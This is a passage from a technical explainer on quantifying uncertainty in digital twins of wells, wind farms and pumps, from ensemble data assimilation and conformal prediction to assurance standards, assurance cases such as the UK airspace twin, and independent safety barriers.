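4. Adjust every model's parameters according to the gap between its simulated measurements and the real ones. Add a different random error to the real measurements for each model, so that the spread of the ensemble reflects the instruments' noise.
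5. Run the updated models forward to get a range of forecasts.

For one parameter and one measurement, the adjustment is:

new parameter = old parameter + K × (measurement + random error − simulated value)

K = C / (V + E)

C is the covariance between the parameter and the simulated value, V is the variance of the simulated value and E is the variance of the measurement error. Suppose the models' permeability averages 100 millidarcies with a standard deviation of 20, and each model's simulated flow is ten times its permeability. The flows then average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200. If the measured flow is 1,100 and its error has a standard deviation of 100, K is 4,000 / (40,000 + 10,000), or 0.08. The average permeability rises by 0.08 × (1,100 − 1,000) to 108, and the standard deviation falls from 20 to about 9. The ensemble should narrow here because the flow contains information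 about the permeability.

### Why the ensemble can miss the truth

The spread of a parameter can also shrink when the measurements carry no information about it. In a small ensemble, two unrelated quantities usually show some correlation by chance, typically about 0.14 (1/√49) across 50 models. The update treats this correlation as real, so one accurate measurement removes about 2% (0.14²) of the variance of a parameter that has no effect on it. As *An Ensemble Information Filter* (2025) explains, the loss grows with the number of measurements, until all the models may share nearly the same value, which researchers call ensemble collapse.

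Silva, Seabra and Emerick (2025), in *Mitigating Loss of Variance in Ensemble Data Assimilation*, measured the loss of variance on an artificial reservoir with 1,530 measurements and 15 uncertain parameters. They added five dummy parameters that had no influence on the simulation, so a correct update would leave their variance unchanged. The table shows how much of the original variance remained after tuning.

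| Ensemble | Real parameters | Dummy parameters | Average misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 models | 24% | 97% | 0.4 |
| 200 models | 14% | 59% | 0.4 |
| 100 models | 9% | 35% | 0.4 |
| 50 models | 3% | 13% | 0.4 |
| 50 models, corrected with machine learning | 42% | 87% | 0.5 |

The collapsed ensemble matches the history as well as the large one, so the misfit can't be used to detect the collapse. If 5,000 models give the right spread, a variance of 3% instead of 24% makes the ranges only about a third as wide as they should be. A P10 to P90 range that narrow would contain the truth about 35% of the time instead of 80%, even if its centre were right. The centre is probably wrong too, since the averages of the dummy parameters moved about 12 times as far with 50 models as with 5,000.

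The usual remedy is localization, which weakens updates that probably rest on chance. Engineers often reduce an update with the distance between a measurement and the part of the reservoir it would change. This doesn't work for a parameter without a location, such as the compressibility of the rock. Silva and colleagues instead used a formula based on the correlation ρ and the number of models N:

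share of the update kept = ρ² / (ρ² + (ρ² + 1) / N)

With 50 models, the formula keeps 95% of the update when the correlation is 0.8 and 33% when it is 0.1. It requires the true correlation, which is unknown, so Silva and colleagues estimated it by training a machine-learning model on the 50 simulations and using it to imitate 5,000 more. The correction prevented the collapse, but the real parameters kept 42% of their variance, compared with 24% in the large ensemble, so their ranges were probably too wide.

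Another remedy, inflation, artificially increases the spread at each update. *Ensemble Kalman Inversion for Geothermal Reservoir Modelling* (2024) reports that both remedies produced ensembles that contained more of the true parameter values in geothermal reservoirs. It also notes that the basic update can only produce combinations of the models in the initial ensemble. If none of those models has a narrow channel of permeable rock in the right place, tuning may be unable to create one.

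A larger ensemble doesn't help if every model leaves out something important, because tuning can still distort the parameters to compensate. *Accounting for model errors in iterative ensemble smoothers* (Evensen, 2018) explains how engineers can estimate the simulator's errors along with its parameters, including errors in the recorded production rates that drive the simulation. But estimating an error from past years improves a forecast only to the extent that the error persists.

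### One artificial reservoir, many forecasts

An experiment around 2000 tested how well teams could quantify the uncertainty of a reservoir forecast. It was part of PUNQ, a project with ten European universities, research institutes and oil companies. One participant built an artificial reservoir, PUNQ-S3, based on a real field. The others received a short geological description, rock properties at the wells and eight years of production data with added noise. They had to forecast how much oil the reservoir would produce over 16.5 years and give an uncertainty range.

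*Adaptive Algorithms for History Matching and Uncertainty Quantification* (Abdollahzadeh, 2014) gives the true total as 3.87 million cubic metres. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Production Forecasts* (2001) reports that the teams' answers varied widely. This is a problem whatever the true total was. All the teams had the same data, so if their ranges differed greatly, a company's view of its risk would depend on which team it hired. Some disagreement was reasonable, because the geological description left room for different assumptions.

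A method called randomized maximum likelihood tunes each model to its own randomly altered copy of the data. Floris, Bush and colleagues (2001), in *Methods for quantifying the uncertainty of production forecasts*, concluded from the experiment that this method gave a biased range. *Quantifying Uncertainty for the PUNQ-S3 Problem in a Bayesian Setting* counters that a correct implementation gives a range that contains the true total, and that an ensemble method gives a similar range. If so, how a team implements a method can matter as much as which one it chooses.

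The later successes are weaker evidence than the original forecasts because the researchers already knew the answer. They will look for a mistake if their range misses the known total, but may stop looking once the range contains it. Abdollahzadeh also obtained ranges close to the truth with three search methods, but only after trying different settings for each on the same reservoir.

The experiment can't measure coverage either, because it had only one true total. A calibrated P10 to P90 range misses one outcome in five, so a single miss doesn't prove that a team was overconfident. The task was also easier than it looks, because each of the six wells had a target of 150 cubic metres a day, which limited the total to about 4 million cubic metres over the 12.5 years of regular production. The teams mainly had to predict when wells would fall short of the target.

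Researchers still use PUNQ-S3, but they change the uncertain parameters and other parts of the set-up. This makes published results difficult to compare directly, as *Physics-Constrained Soft Actor-Critic for Simulator-in-the-Loop Petroleum Reservoir History Matching* (2026) acknowledges.

### Ranges from past errors

Conformal prediction avoids assumptions about the reservoir or the shape of the errors. Developers record how far a model's estimates were from the measurements, using records that they kept out of training, and set the range from those errors. For n past errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, they sort the errors by size and use the one at position:

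k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 past errors and a 90% target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the range extends above and below the estimate by the 90th smallest error. If that error is 60 cubic metres a day and the model estimates a flow of 1,000, the range is 940 to 1,060.

The method works if the new error is equally likely to take any place when ranked by size with the 99 old ones. It then has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest of the 100, in which case the range contains the outcome. Average coverage is therefore at least 90% even if the model is poor, although a poor model produces a wide range.

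The number of past errors limits the coverage the method can guarantee. A 90% range needs at least nine errors and a 99% range at least 99, which would take more than eight years to collect from a well that engineers test once a month. The guaranteed coverage is also an average over many possible sets of past errors. With any one set of 99, the actual coverage of a 90% range typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

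The guarantee rests on exchangeability, the assumption that the old and new errors were equally likely to come in any order. Drift violates this assumption, and the range can then contain fewer outcomes than promised. Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and 90% of outcomes fall within 60 of the estimate. If sand then wears the choke and the estimates become 40 too low on average, only about 70% of outcomes will fall within that range. Wind and solar forecasts also violate the assumption, because errors close in time resemble each other and conditions change, as *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (2026) notes.

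Developers can give recent errors more weight when conditions change gradually, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) describes. If only the inputs change, developers can instead give more weight to past errors from similar conditions. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that this requires estimating how much more common each condition has become. Reweighting can't help with a pressure the well has never had, because there are no past errors at that pressure.

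A further option adjusts the target after every outcome:

new α = old α + γ × (0.10 − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast α adjusts. With γ at 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which widens the next range. A hit raises α by 0.001, so nine hits cancel one miss.

### A test on two wind farms

Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, tested 90% ranges for the output of two British wind farms, Kelmarsh and Penmanshiel, over most of a year each. Six forecasting models produced their own ranges, which Somers corrected using up to 1,000 of the latest errors. Each error is the distance by which the outcome fell outside the range, counted as negative if it fell inside, so the correction can narrow ranges as well as widen them.

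For forecasts one day ahead, the original ranges contained as few as 78% of the outcomes. After the correction, every model's ranges contained close to 90% overall, but some were still unreliable in high winds. The table shows day-ahead coverage at Kelmarsh.

| Model | All winds, original | High winds, original | High winds, one correction | High winds, correction by wind speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
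| Repeats the latest output | 89% | 67% | 75% | 87% |
| ARIMA, a statistical model of past output | 92% | 45% | 53% | 88% |
| Decision trees that learn the range | 83% | 81% | 89% | 88% |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 84% | 73% | 87% | 89% |
| TabPFN, a pretrained neural network | 90% | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| Weather forecasts and a power curve | 92% | 90% | 93% | 90% |

ARIMA's ranges contained 99% of outcomes in light winds but only 45% in high winds. The light-wind result makes the model look cautious overall. A single correction for all conditions can't fix this, so Somers calculated separate corrections for forecast wind speeds below 5, between 5 and 11, and above 11 metres a second. With these corrections, every model's ranges contained at least 87% of outcomes when high winds were forecast, and the ranges were 2–4% narrower on average than with a single correction.

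High winds were rare, but they accounted for more than a third of the energy that fell outside the ranges under a single correction. Separate corrections cut the energy outside the ranges in high winds by over 40%.

Neither correction helps when the weather forecast is wrong. In 16% of the periods with high winds, the forecast had been for average winds, and coverage was only about 55% whichever version of the ranges Somers used. Almost all the energy that fell outside the range in high winds was above it, because the farms produced more than expected.

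Rules that adjust the range after recent misses helped mainly with short-term forecasts. The best of them, chosen with hindsight, improved a combined score for width and misses by 3.5% on average for forecasts half an hour ahead, but worsened it by 1% for forecasts a day ahead. A likely reason is that a day-ahead forecaster learns about a miss only after the weather has changed.

The test covers two onshore farms and leaves out periods of curtailment, which are most common in high winds. The high-wind results also come from fewer independent cases than the nearly 6,000 forecasts at Kelmarsh, because one storm affects many half-hours in a row. Even so, the gap between 92% and 45% is large enough to show that engineers need to check coverage separately in the conditions that matter most.

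### Tracing uncertainty to a twin's parts

A digital twin often connects several models, such as one for the reservoir, one for the choke and one for a pump. To narrow the twin's range, engineers need to know which of these contributes most to it. Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Quantifying and Attributing Submodel Uncertainty in Stochastic Simulation Models and Digital Twins*, propose a method with five steps:

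1. Create several plausible versions of each component model, either by refitting it to random resamples of its data or by drawing from a Bayesian model.
2. Choose a small set of combinations. Five versions of each of six components make 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, but a set of five can include every version once, and two such sets need only ten combinations.
3. Run the twin several times with each combination. Differences between runs of the same combination are noise, while differences between combinations also reflect uncertainty about the components.
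4. Use decision trees to group the results by the version of each component, and calculate how much of the variation each component explains.
5. Repeat this for every observed state of the real system and average the scores.

The same runs give an estimate of the twin's average bias, which is its mean error across the observed states. The estimate varies slightly with the combination of components, and this spread gives a range for the bias. If the range excludes zero, the twin's predictions are probably too high or too low on average.

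Ghasemloo and colleagues first tried the method on an artificial mathematical function with a known average. Over 100 trials, ranges that ignored uncertainty about the components contained the true average 61% of the time. This rose to 82% when the ranges allowed for uncertainty about the random inputs, and to 87% when they allowed for uncertainty about all the components. With only 100 trials, the rise from 82% to 87% could be partly due to chance.

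The digital-twin test used a simulated contact centre over a nine-hour day, with one state every half-hour. The twin predicted how long one group of customers would wait. The ranges for its average bias were −0.33 to −0.12 with conventional statistical components and −0.61 to −0.38 with Bayesian ones, so both versions predicted waits that were too short on average. The most uncertain components were that group's arrivals and service times in the conventional version and a rule for assigning customers to staff in the Bayesian one. The scores therefore depend on how developers build the components as well as on the system.

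The steps would also work for a well or a wind farm, but Ghasemloo and colleagues did not test them on an energy asset. In their experiment, the "real" contact centre was another simulation, which they could run 1,000 times from each state to find the true average wait. A real well provides only one outcome for each state, and a meter that reads 5% low would make a perfect twin look about 5% too high. Ordinary resampling also assumes that records are independent, but a well's successive readings are not. The ranges are valid only if each component has the right structure.

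Averaging over states can also hide errors that cancel out. Engineers could therefore calculate the bias separately for low and high flows, as Somers did with coverage for different wind speeds.

### Can a model warn that it is outside its experience?

Novelty detection compares new inputs with the training data and raises an alarm if they are too different. One simple version measures distance from the average input while allowing for how the inputs normally vary together. For two inputs, it is:

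d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here a and b are the inputs' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is their correlation. Suppose operators opened a choke as the reservoir pressure fell, so the correlation between opening and pressure is −0.9. A reading with the pressure 1.5 standard deviations above average and the opening 1.5 below has a d² of about 2.4. If both are 1.5 above average, d² is 45, although each value is ordinary on its own. If the inputs follow a bell curve, only 1% of normal readings exceed 9.2, so a detector with that threshold would flag only the second reading.

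A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use, because at one reading a minute it means about 14 false alarms a day for each well. Raising the threshold to 23 would reduce this to about one every ten weeks, but the detector would then miss milder departures from the training data. Real inputs also have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the actual number of false alarms could be higher.

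Some alarms are correct but unimportant. An unusually cold day may be new to a flow model without affecting its accuracy. The detector measures how unfamiliar the inputs are, which is only an indirect sign of how wrong the estimate is.

Another approach is to train several models on the same data and treat differences between their predictions as a warning. Flexible models often give different predictions where they have no data, but models that share a wrong assumption can all give the same wrong answer. For example, several straight lines fitted around 16 bar would all give about 250 at 4 bar. A collapsed ensemble is even less useful as a warning, because its models are nearly identical.

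Detectors that check only the inputs miss faults that leave the inputs looking normal, such as a worn choke or a gauge stuck at its usual value. They also miss faults that were already present in the training data, because the faulty inputs match the data the detector was trained on.

Adding more sensors can hide a fault in one of them. With 50 independent inputs, d² averages 50 in normal operation, and 1% of readings exceed about 76. If one sensor is wrong by four standard deviations, d² rises only to about 65, so the detector usually raises no alarm. With two inputs, the same error would give about 17, above the two-input threshold of 9.2. Engineers can catch more of these faults by also checking each sensor separately, but 50 separate checks produce more false alarms.

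Input checks would probably miss one kind of failure seen at the wind farms. When the weather service forecast average winds but high winds came, the models received ordinary inputs, yet their uncertainty ranges failed almost half of the time.

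## How safety-critical industries assess trustworthiness

No single check catches every error a digital twin can make, so someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough before a company relies on the twin. A twin is trustworthy if people can justifiably rely on it for a stated use. This property of the twin is distinct from trust, which is an attitude its users hold.

How much engineers trust a digital twin may not match how trustworthy it is. Engineers on one platform might nearly always follow a pump twin's advice because its 3D display is convincing, although it misses half of all failures. Engineers on another might ignore a twin that catches nine failures in ten, because an earlier version raised too many false alarms. A survey would measure how much the engineers trust each twin, but assessing its trustworthiness requires a record of warnings and failures.

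Trustworthiness also depends on what the twin is used for. A twin that predicts the date of a pump's failure to within two weeks is accurate enough for ordering a part that takes three months to arrive, but not for deciding whether the pump will last a few more days.

### What researchers mean by trustworthiness

Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza (2026), in *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems*, borrow a distinction from philosophy. A system is trustworthy in general if it meets the basic obligations people expect of any digital twin, such as being secure and reliable, and trustworthy for a particular task if it meets that task's obligations. Someone deciding whether to postpone a pump's overhaul needs a system that is trustworthy for that task.

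They then divide trustworthiness into six parts, using an older framework from computer engineering called dependability:

- Availability: the system is ready when people need it.
- Reliability: it keeps giving correct service.
- Safety: it does not cause serious harm.
- Integrity: nobody can alter it improperly.
- Maintainability: engineers can update and repair it.
- Confidentiality: it does not disclose sensitive information.

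Most of these attributes have little to do with whether predictions are right. A digital twin of an oil well that always forecasts 25% too much oil can still be available, secure and easy to maintain.

To see which concerns researchers raise, Lam and colleagues searched three databases in October 2025 for review papers about digital twins. They found 317 different papers, 156 of which discussed trust-related issues in their abstracts. They read 40 papers in full. The abstracts mentioned governance and regulatory compliance most often, followed by cyber security, privacy and ethical AI. Resilience, human factors and reliability came up less often. Papers on energy gave more attention to resilience and reliability, but still less than to cyber security.

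The ranking partly reflects the search terms, which included "governance", "security" and "privacy" but not "reliability" or "accuracy". The terms can't fully explain it, because "resilience" and "human error" were also included and still ranked low. Lam and colleagues also set model accuracy aside as a technical difficulty outside their focus. Their review is good evidence of what researchers discuss when they write about trust, but it doesn't measure how trustworthy digital twins are.

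### DNV's recommended practice

Lam and colleagues found that researchers in aerospace and defence often treat trust as a result of rigorous engineering. Assurance makes that reasoning explicit by producing and reviewing evidence that a system is fit for a stated use. In 2020, DNV published DNV-RP-A204, which it calls the oil and gas industry's first recommended practice for assuring digital twins. It developed the practice with TechnipFMC, a supplier of subsea equipment, and tried it on ten projects with companies including Aker BP.

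DNV derived the method from technology qualification, which it had introduced about two decades earlier to help companies gain acceptance for unproven hardware. A new kind of subsea pump has no record for an operator to judge, so its developers have to state what it must do, and under which conditions, and then collect evidence that it will. A new digital twin has no record either. According to E&P Magazine, DNV treats a twin as a collection of elements with different functions and levels of sophistication. A platform's twin might combine a 3D drawing, a corrosion model and a flow forecast, and evidence for one of them gives little support to the others.

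The October 2023 edition of the practice covers five topics, listed in its summary (DNV, 2023). The table shows how they apply to a twin that predicts pump failures.

| Topic | Example of what an assessor might check |
|---|---|
| Maturity of the organisations | Whether anyone can maintain the model after its developers leave |
| Quality of the twin | Whether its data and failure model are good enough |
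| Risk of relying on it | What happens if it misses a failure |
| Integration and deployment | Whether its warnings reach the people who plan maintenance |
| Operation and maintenance | Whether somebody updates it after a pump's overhaul |

Including organisations is sensible, because an accurate warning is useless if nobody acts on it. Roy Ruså of Petoro, which manages the Norwegian state's petroleum holdings, told E&P Magazine that a twin's quality may be fine while companies neglect to prepare its users.

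DNV's *Taking digital twins from hype to real value* explains that the requirements for a digital twin rise with the criticality of its application. According to OMAE's *Digital Twin Applications to Offshore Systems*, DNV also grades twins from descriptive to fully automated so that it can set clear requirements for each level. Suppose a company uses one failure model both to order spare parts for an export pump and to decide when to overhaul a fire pump. Missing a failure in the export pump delays a repair, but missing one in the fire pump could leave the crew without water to fight a fire. The model therefore requires much stronger evidence for use on the fire pump, even if its error rate is the same for both.

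In an early example, DNV confirmed in March 2023 that Cognite Data Fusion complied with the practice. Cognite (2023) describes the product as a platform that combines and organises data for digital twins. DNV told Oil IT Journal (2023) that its experts had interviewed people, reviewed documents, watched demonstrations and carried out audits. They examined areas including cyber security, data quality, sensor systems, software development and change management. These checks are relevant to a twin that runs on the platform, but they aren't evidence that a failure model built by a Cognite customer is accurate. DNV added that contracts between Cognite and its customers govern the risks of using the product.

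DNV has a commercial interest in the practice. It sells operators guidance on following it, as its *Supporting your organization with digital twin implementation* describes, and sells assessments to vendors of digital twins. Its *Assurance of digital twin solutions* tells vendors they can use the resulting statement for their "commercial efforts". Vendors who pay for an assessment want a favourable one, but DNV also has a reputation to protect, since its statements are worthless if buyers stop believing them.

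Buyers need to check which claims the assessors examined and where the evidence came from. In its *Assurance Statement issued to VisCo AS, Norway* (2021), for example, DNV reports that it validated claims about a digital twin's capability "based on evidence provided by the owner", but assessed the company's organisational maturity independently. The statement expired after about two years, a useful precaution because both the software and the assets it represents change.

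### Maturity levels

A company can also assess its own twin with ISO/IEC's *Digital twin* (2025), an international standard numbered 30186. It has five aspects, each with levels from 1 to 5:

- Convergence: how closely the states of the twin and the asset correspond.
- Capability: what the twin can do, from displaying the asset to running it autonomously.
- Integrated view: how well the twin supports users in different tasks and teams.
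- Time: how the twin handles information about time.
- Trustworthiness: security, data accuracy, reliability and compliance.

The company answers yes-or-no questions and must answer yes to every question at one level before moving to the next. It reports a separate level for each aspect and does not combine them. The table summarises the trustworthiness levels.

| Level | Name | Main requirements |
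|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integral | Minimal security for stored data, limited checks of data accuracy |
| 2 | Secured | Secure transmission, encryption and access controls |
| 3 | Reliable | Reliability across all systems, regular audits, tolerance of faults |
| 4 | Validated | Real-time detection and correction of errors, highly automated security |
| 5 | Trusted | Self-healing, self-optimisation and prediction of security threats |

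None of the 11 trustworthiness questions sets a limit on how far predictions may be from outcomes. "Comprehensive reliability" at level 3 could include correct predictions, but the question includes no measure of it. Under capability, one question at level 5 is whether the twin continuously evaluates its own accuracy. A company can answer yes even if the evaluation shows poor accuracy. A twin that forecasts 1,000 cubic metres a day for a well that produces 800 could still qualify as "predictive", level 3 for capability, because the questions at that level are about whether it makes predictions and runs what-if analyses.

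The names of the levels can also mislead buyers. A twin at the "trusted" level optimises itself without human help, so it needs stronger evidence of accuracy, but the label may lead buyers to ask for less evidence.

The standard's worked example is the twin of a Korean coal-fired power station with two 870-megawatt units and about 39,000 linked sensors. Assessors rated the twin's strengths at level 4 and the area most in need of improvement at level 3. Such a result helps a company plan what to build next, as ISO/IEC intended. The standard covers technological capability and offers no guidance on the outcomes that a twin delivers.

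Other evaluation methods also tend to be descriptive. *Demystifying Digital Twin Buzzword*, a 2023 review, counted ten papers with qualitative measures and three with quantitative ones.

### Building an assurance case

Engineers in safety-critical industries have used assurance cases for decades. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it, and it can explicitly include accuracy. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes its elements. A goal claim states what the system achieves, and the context defines the system and its use. Narrower property claims break the goal into parts that people can check, and each needs evidence. The people preparing the case also record their assumptions and justify choices such as the measure of error.

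Suppose an operator has 12 pumps that inject water into a reservoir and wants to postpone a pump's monthly bearing inspection whenever the twin gives no warning. Its goal claim might be: "At 60–100% of rated speed, the twin warns of at least 90% of bearing failures seven or more days ahead and raises at most one false alarm per pump per year." The table shows a possible case with made-up results.

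| Property claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The vibration sensors are accurate | Comparison with a portable reference instrument | All within 3% |
| The model detects failures in time | Recorded failures of pumps it did not train on | 12 of 12 detected |
| False alarms are rare enough | A one-year trial on all 12 pumps | 5 false alarms |
| The twin gives no advice outside its validation envelope | Simulated readings at other speeds | No advice in 50 tests |

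The false-alarm claim is reasonably well supported. Five alarms in 12 pump-years is 0.42 per pump per year, and if the alarms are independent, the true rate is below 0.88 with 95% confidence.

The model detected all 12 failures, but 12 is too few to support the claimed detection rate of 90% with 95% confidence. A model that catches only 78% of failures would still detect 12 in a row about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the evidence supports a rate of at least 78%. To support 90% with the same confidence, the operator needs 29 failures without a miss, or 46 with one miss.

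The operator has few failures of its own, so all 12 in the test come from another company's pumps. The test therefore also relies on bearings failing in the same way on both sets of pumps. The writers have to justify this assumption, perhaps by showing that the pumps have the same design and run at similar speeds.

The operator could collect data on more failures, on a test bench or from other companies. It could also keep the monthly inspections and use the twin's warnings as an addition to them. A failure the twin misses would then leave the company no worse off than before, as long as crews don't inspect less carefully because they expect a warning. The same 12 detections may be enough evidence for this use. Without a written case, a report of "100% detection" might have persuaded managers to postpone the inspections.

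A long argument can be weak even when every part looks strong. If each of the four property claims independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. The method also can't reveal a claim that nobody thought to include. This case covers bearings, so it gives no assurance that a pump's motor won't burn out.

Evidence about a digital twin's trustworthiness is most useful if it is stored with the twin. Lam and colleagues propose storing machine-readable information in each twin about the quality of its data, its validation history and the decisions that need human oversight. An engineer who connected a pump's twin to a production forecast could then check whether the evidence covers that use.

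### The digital twin of UK airspace

One detailed published case is the digital twin of airspace that NATS, the UK's main provider of air traffic services, is developing with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. It covers the airspace between 19,500 and 66,000 feet that controllers manage from the London Area Control Centre. The twin can replay recorded flights or predict how aircraft would move if controllers gave them different instructions. Its developers use it to train and test AI agents that direct simulated traffic.

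The goal claim is that the digital twin has enough accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses. Accuracy is how closely the twin matches real data, and fidelity is how realistically it represents the airspace. Keane and colleagues divide the argument for this claim into four parts, with 11 main property claims.

| Part of the argument | Example of an error to look for |
|---|---|
| Data pipeline | A record gives "descend when ready" as "descend now" |
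| Virtual environment | The twin treats a minimum speed as an exact speed |
| Trajectory predictor | Simulated aircraft descend at the wrong rate |
| Connection to AI agents | An instruction arrives late or not at all |

Each part depends on the ones before it, which helps the developers locate errors. They compare replayed flights with the processed data before testing the predictor against the replay. If an aircraft is already in the wrong place in the replay, the predictor did not cause that error.

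In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) provide measurements for parts of the case. They tested the predictor on Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft type in this airspace, during descent, the hardest phase of flight to model. They compared the predictor with BADA, the industry's standard model of aircraft performance.

| Average error over one week | Digital twin | BADA | Reduction |
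|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 16.8 | 23.0 | 27% |
| Rate of descent (feet per minute) | 566 | 1,009 | 44% |

The twin meets Keane and colleagues' minimum standard of beating BADA. But the test week began on 1 July 2019, and the predictor's training data came from July to September 2019. Pepper and colleagues don't say whether they excluded that week from training, so the test may include flights the predictor was trained on.

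Being more accurate than BADA also doesn't prove that the model's errors are small enough. If an error of 566 feet per minute lasted for two minutes, the aircraft would be more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height, and controllers normally keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically. Errors of this size may be acceptable for training AI agents to cope with uncertainty, but the case needs to include a justification.

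The predictor can also generate many possible descents to represent factors that controllers don't know, such as an aircraft's weight. Pepper and colleagues compared these with real descents held out of training. The share of aircraft that had finished descending differed by at most 16 percentage points between the simulated and real descents. The simulated descent times would have to shift by an average of 32 seconds to match the real ones.

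Keane and colleagues set no limit for these differences, arguing that a suitable threshold depends on the type of aircraft and the amount of data. For now, they judge whether the distributions look similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones. This is a reasonable way to develop a model, but it can't establish that the match is "sufficient". The overall distribution can also be right while the ranges for individual flights are wrong, for instance if the model gives fast descents to aircraft that descend slowly. Keane and colleagues propose checking more directly whether ranges meant to contain 95% of outcomes do so.

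Evidence for another claim comes from 31 exercises that NATS uses to train air traffic controllers. Trainees had completed each exercise many times on the college's own simulator. The researchers gave the twin the same instructions at the same moments and compared the aircraft's positions in the two simulations every six seconds. Instructors suggested that differences below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically would hardly affect conflicts between aircraft. The average errors for all 31 exercises were well within both limits.

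This is the clearest result in the case because people who understood the intended use chose the thresholds. Its weakness is that averaging across aircraft can hide a large error. If one of 20 aircraft is 10 nautical miles out of place and the others are 0.2 nautical miles out, the average error is only about 0.7 nautical miles. Keane and colleagues propose finding the largest error along each flight, which would identify that aircraft.

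They state that they "do not yet claim" to have assured the twin, even for training AI agents. Their case does not cover safety, and they expect any operational use to need stricter thresholds and a search for ways the system could fail. They also don't know whether assuring the twin and an AI agent separately is enough, since the two together may behave in ways that neither does alone. Live data would add a further difficulty, because developers can check a prediction only after the aircraft have moved. Keane and colleagues note that European and US regulators regard learning in real time as incompatible with current certification.

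An energy company could copy the structure of this case more easily than it could gather comparable evidence. The airspace developers have records of more than 20 million flights, while an operator may have data from a few dozen wells and almost no examples of the failures it most wants to predict.

### Nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators also expect more evidence when the risk is higher. In 2024 the Canadian, UK and US regulators published joint principles, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Under these principles, how an AI system should be managed depends mainly on the consequences of its failure and how autonomous it is. By that reasoning, a twin that suggests when to inspect a pump that has a spare needs much less scrutiny than one that adjusts a reactor's cooling by itself.

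DNV's grading by criticality and level of automation is similar, but an oil company can choose whether to follow DNV's practice unless a contract requires it, whereas a nuclear operator has to satisfy its regulator. The principles do not test accuracy, so the operator still has to show how often the pump twin misses a failure.

### Does a sound process make predictions accurate?

Critics can object that a sound process and good documents don't show that a twin's predictions are right. A company with trained staff, secure software and complete records could still run a reservoir model that matches the past but forecasts badly. The Norwegian oil forecasts give some support to this objection, since they came from established companies making major investment decisions, yet were too high on average.

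Offshore Engineer's *Are O&G Digital Twins Useful?* reports that DNV describes its method as a way to show that a twin predicts performance "within well-defined limits and to a stated level of confidence". DNV also planned for the method to include continuous assessment of the twin's data, algorithms, output and recommendations.

Process checks can find errors that accuracy tests miss. For example, an auditor who asks when a flow meter was last checked against a reference may find one that always reads low. Process checks matter most for rare failures, because a company may never see enough of them to measure a detection rate.

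An assessment supports trust in a digital twin's predictions only if it includes measurements of their accuracy. A data platform can comply with DNV-RP-A204 without making any predictions. A buyer can check a claim that a twin detected 29 of 29 failures on pumps outside its training data if the claim includes the test conditions and dates.

Guidelines also leave much of the statistical work to the people who apply them. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes a significant gap between high-level guidance for assessing twins and methods that engineers can use on real ones. It also warns that assessors can misjudge a twin if they ignore cause and effect. For example, if crews slow down pumps that sound unhealthy but nobody records the sound, slow pumps fail more often in the records. A twin that correctly predicts that slowing a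 pump protects it may then appear wrong.

The benefits that companies report from assurance don't show whether it leads to better predictions. A case study on Digital Twin Hub, a UK website for practitioners, lists greater credibility and market uptake among VisCo's gains from DNV's assessment, which are signs of buyers' trust. A test of trustworthiness would compare the twin's errors before and after the assessment, or compare assessed twins with similar unassessed ones. The second comparison would need care, because companies with accurate twins may be more willing to pay for an assessment.

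## Independent safeguards and human supervision

A digital twin that passes a thorough assessment can still be wrong, so the safety of an oil platform can't rest on the twin's predictions alone. Norwegian regulations require companies to make their equipment and software as reliable as they can, and to assume that some of it will still fail. A barrier is an independent safeguard that stops a failure from growing into an accident. It can be a valve that closes automatically, a crew member who shuts down a pump, or a rule that keeps people away from a crane while it lifts a load.

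Companies often draw their safety barriers in a bow-tie diagram, with an unwanted event, such as a gas leak, in the middle. Causes and preventive barriers go on the left, and consequences and the barriers that limit them go on the right. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025), Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, who work on safety at the Norwegian oil company Equinor, describe several places for AI in the diagram. An AI system could shut down equipment itself, monitor the condition of other barriers, or help operators diagnose a plant when many alarms sound at once. It can also weaken barriers, for example when operators rely on a wrong prediction.

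### Advice, control and safety

The table separates software that advises people, software that controls a process and software that protects it.

| Function | What it does | Example | Software requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Informs a person, who decides | A twin recommends a choke setting | Few established standards |
| Control | Keeps the process running as intended | A controller moves the choke to hold a target pressure | Ordinary engineering standards |
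| Safety | Detects danger and makes the process safe | A shutdown system closes a valve when the pressure is too high | IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 |

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety functions that rely on electronics and software, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process industries such as oil, gas and chemicals. Both standards set strict rules for how developers specify, design, write and check the software, including the operating system it runs on. Suppliers of control functions have much more freedom to choose components and methods.

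The strict rules cover only safety functions because the barrier principle assumes that control software will sometimes fail. If an independent system can shut the process down, nobody has to prove the controller is almost perfect. Safety functions are also simple enough to check thoroughly. An engineer can test a rule that closes a valve above 100 bar far more easily than a neural network with thousands of weights. Markussen and colleagues therefore don't expect petroleum companies to put AI into safety functions soon.

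This approach works less well where stopping is dangerous. A floating drilling rig uses thrusters to hold its position and could drift away from the well if they were switched off, so it needs a second, independent control system. Makers of aircraft, trains and cars often have to develop the control function itself to a very high standard. This is expensive, but they can spread the cost over many identical vehicles.

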